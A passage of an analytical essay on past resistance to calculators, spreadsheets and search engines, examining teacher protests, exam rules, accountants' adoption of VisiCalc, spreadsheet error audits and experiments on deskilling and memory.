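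John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma, led the group. He had a commercial interest in the dispute, since his company sold back-to-basics mathematics books, and Education Week reported in 1993 that most state textbook selection committees had rejected them for not following the NCTM's guidelines. He told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that calculators had their place in high school and perhaps in junior high. He objected to their use in the elementary years, when he thought children needed tedious practice to acquire a feeling for numbers.

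An anonymous video caption from 2026, *Math Teachers Stage a Calculated Protest Over Calculator Use in Elementary Classrooms*, puts the number of picketers at about twenty. It reads like a newspaper story from the time of the protest but cites no source, so the figure is uncertain. If the caption is reliable, the two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. One picketer let her own high school students use calculators, and the NCTM's president-elect replied that the council meant calculators for children who already knew their "math facts".

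Later accounts exaggerate the size of the protest and date it too early. In an article for the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, Sonny Iroche, who heads an AI company, writes that teachers in the United States and Europe protested from the mid-1960s onwards and that the protests peaked "dramatically" in 1986. He adds that some educators held "calculator dumps", where they threw the machines away. He gives no source for any of this, and pocket calculators did not go on sale until 1970. The OpenEd Daily's *No ChatGPT Until High School* dates a photograph of picketing teachers to 1969, which is also too early. Its writer thinks the teachers had a point, so people who want to make critics of AI look foolish are not the only ones who make this mistake.

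Mathematical Mysteries' *History* correctly gives the date and place of the protest and Saxon's part in it. Three of its four references are Instagram and Facebook posts, and the fourth is a 1986 newspaper article. A picture with a good slogan spreads easily through such sources, unlike a table of survey answers. But the surveys are far better evidence of what teachers thought, and they show that most wanted to delay calculators rather than exclude them.

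### Slow adoption in class

Most teachers were slow to follow the NCTM's advice. Ellington cites Suydam's 1982 finding that fewer than 20 percent of elementary teachers and fewer than 36 percent of high school teachers gave students access to calculators during mathematics lessons. In September 1986, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011), few mathematics teachers in Kansas regularly used calculators as learning tools, and none in the Lawrence school district did.

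Calculators were slow to enter classrooms partly because parents and teachers opposed them. Suydam told the Los Angeles Times that this opposition explained why calculators were still scarce there more than ten years after their price collapsed. At a 1982 meeting covered by Education Week, one speaker said that many teachers preferred the methods they had learned themselves. He said people become attached to the arithmetic they studied and think that "if it was good enough for them, it's good enough for everyone."

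Calculators also went unused for more ordinary reasons. The government of Alberta had officially encouraged them in every grade since 1981. Worth (1986), in *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet*, asked what had come of this and answered, "Not much!" She thought the main cause was the microcomputer, which had absorbed the energy of the teachers most interested in technology. She quotes a colleague who found it curious that people who had doubted the value of calculators had no reservations about a computer in every elementary classroom. In Missouri, most of the teachers who had never used a calculator in class knew of only two uses for one, doing sums and checking them, so they may have lacked lessons to use it in rather than opposed it.

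Children began using calculators without waiting for their teachers to accept them. In a national assessment that Suydam cites, 75 percent of nine-year-olds and 85 percent of seventeen-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one. Everill quotes a Princeton school administrator who had already said in 1976 that the danger might be a school "not dealing with the question because the kid has them anyway".

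### Schools and examiners set the terms

School districts and examination boards made the large decisions. In October 1987, Chicago began giving calculators costing almost $10 each to all 200,000 of its pupils in grades 4 to 8. *In 'Bold Stroke,' Chicago To Issue Calculators to All 4th-8th Graders* (Rothman, 1987) reports that about 2,000 teachers had attended workshops that summer. The city planned to test its pupils every quarter, measuring computation without calculators and harder skills with them.

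Saxon said that the officials responsible "ought to be thrown in jail". He pointed out that Japanese pupils, who did not use calculators in class, had done far better than Americans in an international study. This comparison is poor evidence against calculators, because American and Japanese schools differed in many other ways. The NCTM's outgoing president had used the same study a year earlier to argue that American teachers spent too little time on each topic.

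In 1988 the NCTM asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse its policy. Mathis (1988) reports in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that the request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting. Several of them had deep reservations, and West Virginia's superintendent suggested that students should master basic computation first. They eventually endorsed the policy, with an added clause that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills". The article's headline makes this endorsement sound like a rejection.

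In the autumn of 1990, the College Board's trustees decided to allow calculators in the SAT, its university entrance test, for the first time from spring 1994. Questions about calculators had helped to delay the vote by about a month, according to *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990). By then the fierce criticism was aimed at another part of the plan, a compulsory essay, which the trustees made optional.

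The SAT's decision to allow calculators gave other examiners a reason to do the same. In the late 1990s California State University decided to let new students use them in its mathematics placement exam, and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction*) that the aim was to make the exam more like the SAT. Ellington writes that by 2000 graphing calculators were the rule in high schools. People still argued about how and when to use them, though, and an editorial in a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication observed, more than a quarter of a century after the first arguments, that there was nothing close to a consensus on calculators in the classroom.

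### Texas Instruments and the limited machine

Hewlett-Packard and Casio were ahead of Texas Instruments in graphing calculators. According to Everill, who draws on Keith Houston's history of the pocket calculator, Texas Instruments caught up by working with teachers on lesson materials and training, and with textbook publishers, so that a school could buy a calculator together with a way of teaching with it. Teachers had been asking for this kind of help since the 1970s, when they wanted to know when to use calculators and how to justify the choice to parents.

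Texas Instruments also found that teachers did not want calculators to improve as fast as computers did, because they had to rewrite lessons for every new model. The long dispute over basic skills had also convinced many people that students should do some of the work themselves. The TI-84 Plus, which is still allowed in exams, has hardly changed since its release in 2004, and Everill thinks it suits teachers because its functions are limited.

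In Pittsburgh's schools, the demand for calculators came from teachers. Some had tried early Casio models in pilot courses and liked them, according to Education Week (1991). The district's head of mathematics then asked for money and bought 1,000 TI-81s, made by Casio's competitor Texas Instruments, for students in advanced courses.

Earlier objections partly shaped the calculator that schools accepted in the 1990s and 2000s. Everill concludes that this outcome was not inevitable. Teachers, publishers and one manufacturer had settled on a device that still let students practise the skills the critics wanted to protect.

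### England changes its mind

England had allowed calculators in primary school more widely than most countries. In an international comparison, 98 percent of its ten-year-olds were in classes where the teacher allowed calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with an international average of 46 percent. The figure would include a class that used calculators only once a term, so it does not show that English children relied on them.

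In 2012 the government announced that it would bar calculators from the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds, which until then had included one paper with calculators and one without. The ban took effect in 2014. Under a new national curriculum the same year, schools were to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, for pupils whose written and mental arithmetic was already secure. A Scottish committee had recommended almost the same approach in 1977.

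In *BusinessDay*, Iroche writes that no serious educator today would call banning calculators the right decision, yet a national government banned them for one age group decades after they became ordinary. The resistance came from ministers, while teachers were already allowing calculators. The ban shows that the terms on which a tool is used can change after it has been adopted. It does not prove that calculators had done any damage, since a government can act on a belief without evidence.

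Older English pupils kept their calculators. In GCSE mathematics, the main examination at 16, they may use one in two of the three papers.

### What examination rules allow in 2026

American students may now use a calculator throughout the mathematics section of the SAT, and the testing software has one built in. But the College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* excludes phones, anything that can connect to the internet, and calculators with a computer algebra system, which is software that manipulates symbols as well as numbers. Such a system can factor x² − 5x + 6 into (x − 2)(x − 3), a step that an algebra question may be testing.

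Texas Instruments' *What calculators are allowed on the SAT® exam?* says the company's more powerful calculators have been prohibited since August 2025, while the TI-84 Plus is still allowed. It calls the exclusion a change of policy, but the College Board calls it a clarification. Texas Instruments warns customers that some of its packaging is out of date.

Examiners have adopted the calculator with restrictions, fairly consistently forbidding it only for the skills they are trying to measure. English 11-year-olds are tested on arithmetic, so they may not use even the simplest model. SAT candidates are tested on algebra, so they may use a calculator for arithmetic and graphs but must do the algebra themselves. The College Board still permits computer algebra in its Advanced Placement exams, which cover university-level material, because it does not interfere with what those exams are meant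 to assess.

Chicago's plan to test pupils both with and without calculators rested on the same idea. Such testing works because an exam lasts only a few hours and an invigilator can see what is on the desk. Homework has always been harder to control. Everill writes that even the most enthusiastic teachers of the 1970s knew students were probably using calculators for it when they were not supposed to. When she recently searched an app store for mathematics games for her children, she found many AI tools for doing their homework.

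## What sales, job and error records show about spreadsheets

There is very little record of accountants fighting the spreadsheet, even though they and their clerks, unlike mathematics teachers, made their living doing the arithmetic that it took over. This is evidence against the idea that practitioners generally resist such tools.

### Who bought VisiCalc, and who doubted it

Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston, bought an Apple computer in 1978 but could not find much use for it at work. He then saw a prototype of VisiCalc in a computer shop and became the program's first registered owner. "I was flabbergasted," he told Goldstein in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a report for the American radio network NPR. In *The Television Program Transcripts*, from a PBS documentary about the personal computer industry, Dan Bricklin describes another accountant who "started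 shaking" when he saw VisiCalc and said that it would do in an hour what he did all week.

Five years after the launch, Levy (1984) reported in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* that the program had made accountancy "almost sexy". He heard of one accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days and then sent it by courier to the client, who praised him for working overtime.

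The sales records also show quick adoption, though only after the first few months. *VisiCalc 1979*, by Jennings, a partner in the company that published VisiCalc, puts shipments of the $99.50 program at 1,293 copies by the end of October 1979, two weeks after the launch. *VisiCorp 1978-1984*, a business school case study (Rumelt, 2003), reports total sales of 100,000 by spring 1981, and Levy gives more than 700,000 by 1984. PBS's narrator calls the start slow, whereas Fylstra (2004), in *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, remembers sales taking off at once. Fylstra founded the publishing company, so he had reason to remember it that way, and Jennings's monthly figures support the narrator. They add up to about 7,600 copies by the end of March 1980, and in that month the company shipped only 687, about half as many as in its first two weeks. It therefore sold more than 90,000 of the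 first 100,000 copies over the next year or so.

The doubters VisiCalc's makers recall were professors and programmers. They doubted that the program was useful or would sell, which is not the same as resisting it. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), Bricklin said a Harvard professor had advised him to drop the idea because financial forecasting tools already existed. In an oral history with Frankston, Bricklin recalls another professor telling him that his competition was the back of an envelope, because "senior executives don't do this stuff." Frankston told Holmes, a journalist writing for an accountants' magazine, that finance people wanted the program once they had tried it, while programmers were "underwhelmed".

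By March 1984, an accountant could be cited as someone too fond of the spreadsheet. In an interview that Rumelt reprints, the president of VisiCalc's publisher was promoting a new system that divided the screen into windows. He said his "most pathological case" was a certified public accountant who was sure he wanted to keep using VisiCalc.

Most of this evidence comes from people who sold VisiCalc or liked it. An accountant who refused to use it would not have registered a copy, and a journalist writing about its popularity had little reason to look for him. The accountants in these stories also had the most to gain. Don Jackson, who had between 40 and 50 clients in Cincinnati, told Levy that he used to work everything out with a hand calculator and have an employee check it. The spreadsheet eliminated most of that checking, but Levy doesn't quote the employee. There is good evidence that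 some accountants were enthusiastic, but almost none about what their clerks thought.

Accountants were keener on some new programs than on others. Alan Sangster, a historian of accounting, told Holmes that fear for their status may help to explain why they did not take up expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. In the late 1980s he had written that such systems would take away accountants' skills. Another professor, Miklos Vasarhelyi, published six books on artificial intelligence in accounting between 1989 and 2004, and stopped because only academics seemed interested. If Sangster is right, accountants welcomed a program that did their sums but were wary of programs that would make some of their judgements. That would fit librarians' reaction to search engines, which also depended on which tasks they saw as their own. But accountants may also have passed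 over expert systems because they did not work well enough.

### Company computer departments

Data-processing departments, which ran companies' large central computers, had more power to lose than accountants did. Before the personal computer, a manager who wanted figures sent the department a request and, according to eWEEK, might get a thick stack of printout a few days later. As for the alternatives, Rumelt puts the price of earlier financial modelling languages at $20,000 and more, and Strategic Finance says that renting time on a shared computer to run such tools cost over $1,000 a month. By 1984 a manager could buy a personal computer for $3,000 and Lotus 1-2-3 for $500, and did not have to ask the department for anything.

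Levy describes how the chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, could not get the information he wanted from his own experts. He took an Apple computer and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he called the experts in and showed them how he had found it himself. "He cut them off at the knees," said Theodore Stein, an assistant vice president in data processing. The following week they all came to learn VisiCalc. Although Stein was on the losing side of this change, he became devoted to spreadsheets and called his habit "almost an obsession".

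Managers at other companies also bought computers without waiting for their companies to adopt them. When Jennings visited Tandy, which made a rival computer, he saw Apple computers that managers had bought to run VisiCalc.

According to eWEEK, computer executives had mixed feelings about personal computers. The machines cost less than extending the central system to everyone, but the new users needed a lot of technical support and soon began demanding data from the mainframe. The executives' complaints were about workload and budgets. Neither Levy nor eWEEK describes a department that refused to approve or support the machines, though some may have.

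### Why cheaper arithmetic meant more analysis

Changing one figure on a paper spreadsheet could take Sneider a day of erasing and adding up again, while VisiCalc did it in seconds. Jackson told Levy that when a client's billing plan assumed an interest rate of 15 percent and the client asked what would happen at 18 percent, he used to have to redo the whole sheet. He said that such work had taken twenty hours and now took fifteen minutes.

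That is an eightyfold saving, and there would have been far less work if clients had not started asking more questions. Suppose that on paper a client asks one "what if" question, which takes 20 hours of arithmetic and 2 hours of setting up the problem and discussing the answer. With a spreadsheet, the client asks twelve. The arithmetic now takes 12 × 0.25 = 3 hours, but the setting up and discussion take 12 × 2 = 24. The total rises from 22 hours to 27, although each question takes about a tenth of the time it did on paper. The same saving can therefore reduce the demand for clerks, who do the arithmetic, and increase the demand for accountants, who set up the problems and discuss the answers.

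People at the time did say that spreadsheets led to more questions. A congressional aide told Levy that he used to barely have time to do the totals, but could now try out ordering more or fewer tanks. Executives who had been content with quarterly figures began to want them monthly, weekly or even daily. Frankston noticed that people who would once have guessed "feel obligated to run the numbers", which suggests that they did some of the extra analysis to make their decisions look respectable.

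But more analysis does not necessarily require more accountants. Clients could answer many questions themselves with a spreadsheet, and Levy reports that senior executives who learned the program no longer had to rely on their subordinates. Sneider built an elaborate model for a client who was considering buying an artificial turf factory for $12 million. The client did not buy the factory and instead started a business selling spreadsheet templates.

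### The clerks and the accountants

In his BBC article, Tim Harford says there are 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, and credits the figures to Planet Money, an NPR podcast. They probably come from the programme described in Alabama Public Radio's *Episode 606 Spreadsheets*, whose notes describe Levy's 1984 essay as more than thirty years old. If so, the comparison ends in about 2015, and people who quote it as current are using old figures. Goldstein, a Planet Money reporter, told the same story on NPR without giving numbers.

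Neither Harford nor Goldstein names the official statistics behind the claim. This matters because the totals depend on whether bookkeepers count as clerks and auditors as accountants, and the government has revised its list of occupations several times since 1980.

The net gain of 200,000 jobs doesn't show what happened to the clerks. All 400,000 might have retrained as accountants and been joined by 200,000 newcomers, or none might have retrained and 600,000 graduates might have taken the new jobs. The totals would also be the same if every departing clerk had chosen to retire and not been replaced, so Harford goes beyond his figures when he writes that spreadsheets put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work. Finding out would require following individual clerks from job to job.

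The totals also need comparing with the growth of the workforce. Total American employment grew by roughly half between 1980 and 2015. If there were one million accountants in 1980, they would have needed another 500,000 just to keep their share of all jobs, so only 100,000 of the 600,000 they gained could be due to the spreadsheet or anything else. If there were two million clerks, they would have needed to gain a million, so a fall of 400,000 would leave them 1.4 million short. These starting figures are round numbers chosen for the example, but any realistic ones would also make the accountants' gain smaller and the clerks' loss larger.

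It is also unclear how much of either change the spreadsheet caused. According to Holmes, firms such as Sage and QuickBooks released software in the 1990s that combined the ledger, payroll and stock records. These programs replaced a bookkeeper's daily work more directly than spreadsheets did. Accountants would have gained work from the growing number of businesses and from new tax and reporting laws even without the spreadsheet. Separating these causes would require comparing similar firms that adopted spreadsheets at different times, or a similar method.

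So the job figures count against a prediction that computers would wipe out accountancy, but people whose jobs are more like the clerk's than the accountant's can take no comfort from them. The figures also don't measure how accountants learn. Karen McBride, a professor of accounting at the University of Portsmouth, told Holmes that junior staff who no longer do routine tasks may lack practical experience, even though the work was often repetitive.

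### The warnings about hidden formulas

Levy admired the spreadsheet but warned about its hidden formulas. Somebody works out the numbers in a paper ledger, whereas an electronic spreadsheet calculates them with formulas that the reader doesn't see. Mitch Kapor, whose company sold Lotus 1-2-3, told Levy that someone looking at the final results has "no way of knowing what the rules are, unless somebody tells you". Levy thought people trusted the results anyway because they looked authoritative and came from a computer.

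A hidden assumption can reverse a conclusion. In one of Levy's examples, a widget company raises its price by 5 percent, and a study shows that it will then sell 6 percent fewer widgets. Its revenue changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, a fall of just over 1 percent. An employee who wants to impress investors might instead enter a 1 percent drop in units sold, which changes the factor to 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04, so the price rise appears to increase revenue by 4 percent. Both versions look tidy on the screen. Kapor knew of an investment firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets and had built its own model to correct for it.

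Levy cites an August 1984 *Wall Street Journal* report about a Texas oil and gas company that lost millions of dollars on an acquisition, traced the loss to spreadsheet errors, and fired several executives.

Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, later collected audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. In a 2008 revision of his review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, he counted 113 spreadsheets from audits since 1995, 88 percent of which contained errors. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only errors that threw a result off by at least 5 percent, while other auditors also counted smaller ones. Some audits covered only large or financially important spreadsheets, so the 88 percent figure probably overstates how often household budgets contain mistakes.

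Panko also reported errors per formula, which makes the high total less surprising. He concluded that even carefully built spreadsheets have errors in 1 percent or more of their formula cells. If each formula independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a sheet with 200 formulas is entirely right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. About 87 percent of such sheets would therefore contain at least one error, although many of the errors would be harmless.

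Panko's audits show that the fault Levy warned about was still common after most businesses had adopted the spreadsheet. They do not show that spreadsheets are worse than paper, because they include no paper ledgers to compare with. A wrong figure on a paper ledger also spoiled every later figure that depended on it, as Bricklin found when he did such exercises by hand at Harvard. People kept using spreadsheets because they were worth having even with the mistakes.

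A mistake in a single formula can be very expensive. Harford recounts that JP Morgan lost $6 billion on trades partly because one of its spreadsheets divided a measure of risk by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the risk looked half as large as it was.

The best-known spreadsheet error in research is in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which politicians cited in favour of cutting public spending. It reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 percent of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1 percent a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, could not reproduce this result from public data and obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's working spreadsheet. One formula stopped five rows too early, leaving out five countries. In 2013, Herndon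 and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated that these economies had grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year.

The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 of those 2.3 percentage points. Most of the difference came from years of data that the paper had left out and from its method of averaging, which gave New Zealand's single year of high debt as much weight as Britain's nineteen. Economists can reasonably disagree about how to weight countries. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their broader finding that high debt goes with slower growth. For three years the paper's readers had seen only the results, and Herndon found the missing rows because he could look at the formulas.

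## Experiments on whether calculators and search engines weaken skill

Spreadsheet audits like Panko's count the mistakes people make with the tool, but they cannot show whether years of use have made people worse at the same work without it. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that trains it. Many parents and teachers feared that calculators would cause it. Researchers were testing calculators in classrooms by the 1970s, and such experiments are the best evidence on the third claim in the argument from precedent, that the critics' fears proved wrong.

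### Testing with the tool and without it

An experiment can show whether a tool weakens a skill only if it tests people without the tool. Suppose two classes take the same arithmetic course, one with calculators and one without. At the end, the calculator class averages 85 marks in a test with calculators, and the other class averages 70 with pencil and paper. If the calculator class then averages only 58 in a similar test on paper, its pupils have learned less arithmetic than the others, even though they scored higher in the first test.

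Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, called the effect on a test taken without calculators a "maintenance" effect and the effect on a test taken with them an "extension" effect. Later researchers kept these terms.

In a typical experiment, *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, 175 sixth graders in six classes studied the same material for 25 days. Four classes had calculators and two used only pencil and paper. The pupils took tests before the course, after it and again later. The researcher assigned whole classes at random, which is easier than assigning pupils individually but leaves more to chance, because one good teacher can raise the marks of an entire class.

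It is also hard to keep a control group from using a cheap tool. In another experiment with sixth graders, reported in *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, ten control-group pupils admitted using calculators at home. Excluding them made no significant difference to the results, but other pupils may have used calculators without admitting it.

### Hembree's exception for fourth grade

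Hembree combined 79 research reports, which gave him 529 effects on achievement and attitude. He published the calculator results in 1986 with his supervisor, Donald Dessart. About 70 percent of the later studies that Ellington collected refer to his work.

He found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at arithmetic and problem solving on paper in every grade except grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Pupils of low or high ability did neither better nor worse on the paper tests.

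American schools at the time generally introduced the multiplication tables in second and third grade and expected pupils to master them in fourth. So the harm appeared at about the point one would expect from the Scottish committee's argument about multiplication tables. That explanation is plausible but unproven. The result may also be due to chance, because examining many grades separately makes a bad result in one of them more likely. Hembree and Dessart took it seriously enough to warn that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times".

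Ellington's later meta-analysis could do little to settle the matter, because nearly 70 percent of her studies included pupils in grades 8 to 12. Kindergarten and first grade appeared in one study each, and second grade in none. She recommended calculators in all school mathematics, but only for experimentation and recreation up to second grade, where she thought they were unnecessary for learning basic computation. Her advice for the youngest children is close to what most teachers wanted in the 1979 surveys.

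### Which pupils kept their arithmetic

Dessart also supervised Ellington, who followed Hembree's method with studies from 1983 to June 2000. She completed her dissertation in 2000 and published the analysis in a journal in 2003. Her 53 studies produced 307 effects. These were her average effect sizes for computation, meaning the actual working out of sums:

| Test | Low ability | Mixed ability | High ability |
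|---|---|---|---|
| Without a calculator | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| With a calculator | 0.51 | 0.32 | Too few results to separate |

"Mixed ability" mostly means ordinary classes that the researchers had not divided by ability. The figure of 0.32 also includes a few results from high-ability pupils.

The results from tests taken with a calculator confirm only that calculators help people calculate, which hardly anyone had denied. They compare pupils who had a calculator in the test with pupils who were taught and tested without one. An effect size of 0.32 means that the average pupil with a calculator did better than about 63 percent of the pupils without.

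Critics feared that pupils who used calculators would do worse on tests without them. On those tests, the average effect for mixed-ability classes was 0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.01 to 0.18. The interval includes zero, so the small gain is not statistically significant, but the largest average loss within it is only 0.01, which makes this the best single result against the critics. Low-ability pupils gained significantly. On paper tests of problem solving, pupils of all abilities gained slightly, with an average effect of 0.12.

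For high-ability pupils, however, the ten effects on unaided computation ranged from −1.33 to 0.54, and six were negative. The effects varied so much that Ellington gave their average of −0.31 only as a description, without testing whether it was significant. She thought calculators might have held back these pupils' pencil-and-paper skills.

High-ability pupils also did worse without a calculator in a broader category that Ellington called composite operational skills. The average effect was −0.23, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.01. Ellington wrote in her abstract that calculators had "neither helped nor hindered" these pupils' skills, which is too reassuring, because an interval that runs from a loss of nearly half a standard deviation to practically no change does not rule out a loss.

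Graphing calculators also had a negative effect when Ellington examined them separately. Pupils who had learned with them scored significantly lower on computation when tested without them, with an average effect size of 0.27. This result rests on only four effects, and Ellington calculated that two more studies finding no difference would make it non-significant. That is too little evidence to base a policy on, but it fits poorly with the claim that research found no harm anywhere.

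### Weeks, months and years

Most of Ellington's studies were short compared with a school career. Pupils used calculators for more than 30 days in almost 60 percent of them, and the longest lasted 650 days, but seven studies involved only an examination and no teaching period.

Only three studies retested pupils after a set delay, which ranged from two to twelve weeks. They gave Ellington four effects for basic skills tested without a calculator, all small and negative, with an average of −0.14 and a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.11. This is no significant evidence that pupils who had used calculators forgot more, but so few results could easily have missed a moderate loss. She could not assess whether pupils transferred what they had learned to other areas of mathematics, because she had only three effects, all from tests with a calculator.

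These pupils also received the same teaching as the control groups, apart from the calculator. The results therefore provide little evidence about children who use a calculator instead of learning arithmetic on paper, which is what the strongest critics feared would happen.

*Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, by Foxman and Duffin, describes an English project that began in 1986 and, with a continuation, ran until 1992. Children had calculators from the age of six, and their teachers did not teach the standard written methods. Duffin, who evaluated the project, reported that mental arithmetic developed alongside calculator use and that many children met decimals and negative numbers earlier than usual. A similar Australian project, which ran from 1990 to 1994 and had control groups without calculators, produced very similar results.

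These projects are encouraging, but they ran in schools that had agreed to take part, with teachers who had changed their whole approach to mathematics. Foxman and Duffin warn against expecting other schools to get the same results without the same support. The English project also deliberately gave up written long division, which anyone who values that skill would call deskilling. The Scottish committee had thought a general idea of long division was enough.

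Comparisons between countries cannot settle the long-term question. Foxman and Duffin point out that Switzerland and Korea kept calculators out of lessons until late in secondary school and did very well in a 1991 study, but France had not banned them and also did well. England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in its schools. Those scores fell between 1982 and 1987 as calculators became more common, while scores in some other topics rose. But pupils with higher number scores tended to have more experience with calculators, perhaps because they came from richer homes.

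Boyle and Farreras (2015), in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, gave 200 American college students ten arithmetic questions from a 1932 test for third graders and randomly assigned them to work with or without a basic calculator. Fifty-six percent of the students with a calculator got everything right, compared with 33 percent of those without. Nobody with a calculator got 92 × 34 wrong, while 22 of the 97 students without one did. These results show how much the calculator helped, which people can easily mistake for evidence about skill.

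The difference in average marks comes to an effect size of about 0.7, which measures how much a calculator helps during the test. Boyle and Farreras could not show a decline in skill because they had no comparable students from before the calculator, though a critic may still find it alarming that two thirds of college students could not get full marks on third-grade arithmetic by hand. The calculator was little use to students who did not know which calculation to do. In one problem, Jane had $2.75, Mary had 95 cents more than Jane, and students had to work out the total. Eighteen students with calculators got it wrong, as did 20 without.

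The third claim holds for calculators among average pupils who also learn arithmetic in the ordinary way, at least over a few months. It is doubtful for nine-year-olds and the most able pupils, and it has hardly been tested for people who have relied on calculators since early childhood.

### Remembering what a computer will keep

The best-known experiments on search engines test memory. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), published in *Science*, reported four. The New York Times described one in which people typed 40 pieces of trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the other half that it would erase it.

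Across the experiments, people who expected to have access to the information later remembered less of it than people who expected to lose it, but were better at remembering where to find it. This is an example of cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid for mental work that one would otherwise do oneself.

Sparrow did not think people were becoming less intelligent. According to eSchool News' *Google effect leads to changes in memory* (2011), she compared relying on the internet with relying on the memory of a friend or colleague. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study had not used the internet, and people might have behaved the same way if they had written the trivia in notebooks or told it to friends. It also saw no evidence of irreversible change.

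Participants who expected the computer to erase the trivia remembered more of it than the others, although both groups were used to having search engines. This suggests that people were choosing what to remember rather than that their memory was damaged. The experiment does not show what happens to someone who makes the same choice every day for twenty years.

Another of Sparrow's experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or difficult trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to identify the colour. If a word is already on someone's mind, its meaning can distract them and slow their answer. After difficult questions, participants were slower to identify the colour of words such as "Google". Sparrow and her colleagues took this as a sign that the participants were thinking about looking things up.

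Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) and did not find the effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an online record of replications, lists the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as theirs as 26 percent for the first round of participants and 45 percent for both rounds combined. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent.

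Sparrow objected that the replication differed from her experiment. She had given people a new six-digit number to remember before each word, to keep their minds busy, whereas the replication used one number for a whole series of words. She also thought some of the computer words were out of date, since she had run the experiment in 2006. Camerer and colleagues had asked for her materials and comments beforehand but received no reply. They thought it implausible that the different use of the numbers explained the failure to replicate, but could not rule it out.

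In 2019 researchers in Berlin tried again, with new words and a new number each time, and published the result as *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. They analysed 89 of their 117 participants, leaving out the oldest to make the sample more like Sparrow's undergraduates. After difficult questions, people averaged 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and including the older participants strengthened that conclusion. Yet 73 percent of those who answered a question about their habits said they would normally look up a hard question on the internet, so people can evidently rely on search without being slowed down by words related to it.

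The failed replication covers only part of the "Google effect". Camerer's team examined 21 papers and generally repeated only the first experiment in each that had reported a significant effect, so they did not repeat the experiment with the saved and erased trivia. That experiment's result still calls for caution. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that eight of the 21 findings failed to replicate, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the originals.

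### A search engine against a university library

In *A day without a search engine* (2014), Chen, Jeon and Kim compared web search with the older way of finding information. Their 2010 working paper describes the first part of the experiment, which took place at the University of Michigan. They took a random sample of queries from a major search engine, removed those that made sense only on the web, and turned the rest into questions.

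Some of the 244 participants used the web, and others worked in the university library without it. Half the participants each searched for answers to five questions, while the other half watched and kept a log. Searchers in the library could consult a reference librarian twice. The researchers paid searchers according to the quality of their answers, so that they had no incentive to give up early.

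Web searchers answered 99.7 percent of the 305 questions, and library searchers 90.2 percent. When both groups found an answer, the search took an average of 7 minutes on the web and 22 in the library. In the published version, Chen and colleagues also report that on factual questions, web searchers were right 66 percent of the time and library searchers 43 percent.

Raters found the library's sources more trustworthy and authoritative but the web's more relevant, and they rated the two about equal in overall quality. The raters in the first part were graduate students training in library and information services, so they are unlikely to have favoured the web out of ignorance. On this evidence, Michael Gorman was wrong about the irrelevance of Google's results but had a point about authority.

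Questions taken from a search engine may have favoured the web, because people tend to search for what they expect to find there. The researchers therefore added questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, an online reference service. The web was still faster for these, taking 9 minutes against 19, but the raters gave the library's sources higher marks for overall quality. The National Science Foundation and a Google research award helped pay for the work.

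The experiment shows that search engines saved a great deal of time, which is a strong argument for using them, but not whether they weakened anyone's skill. By 2010 most of the participants had probably been searching the web for years, and some of their trouble in the library may have come from never having learned to use one. To test for a loss of skill, the researchers would have needed people who knew libraries well and had not grown used to the web, who were already becoming rare. The librarians' worry that students would lose the ability to judge sources, which students may never have had, would need a different test. For search, the third claim is therefore mostly unproven, though the memory experiments give no reason for alarm.

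### Working adults and the skill of noticing errors

Almost all of this evidence comes from schoolchildren and students. A child who gets a calculator too soon may fail to learn a skill, whereas an accountant who took up VisiCalc at forty already had the skill, which might weaken from lack of use. Experiments with sixth graders cannot show how quickly that happens. The sales figures, job counts and error audits for spreadsheets cannot show it either, because none of them measures what accountants could do without the program. For the spreadsheet, the third claim has support on jobs, at least for accountants, but practically none on skill.

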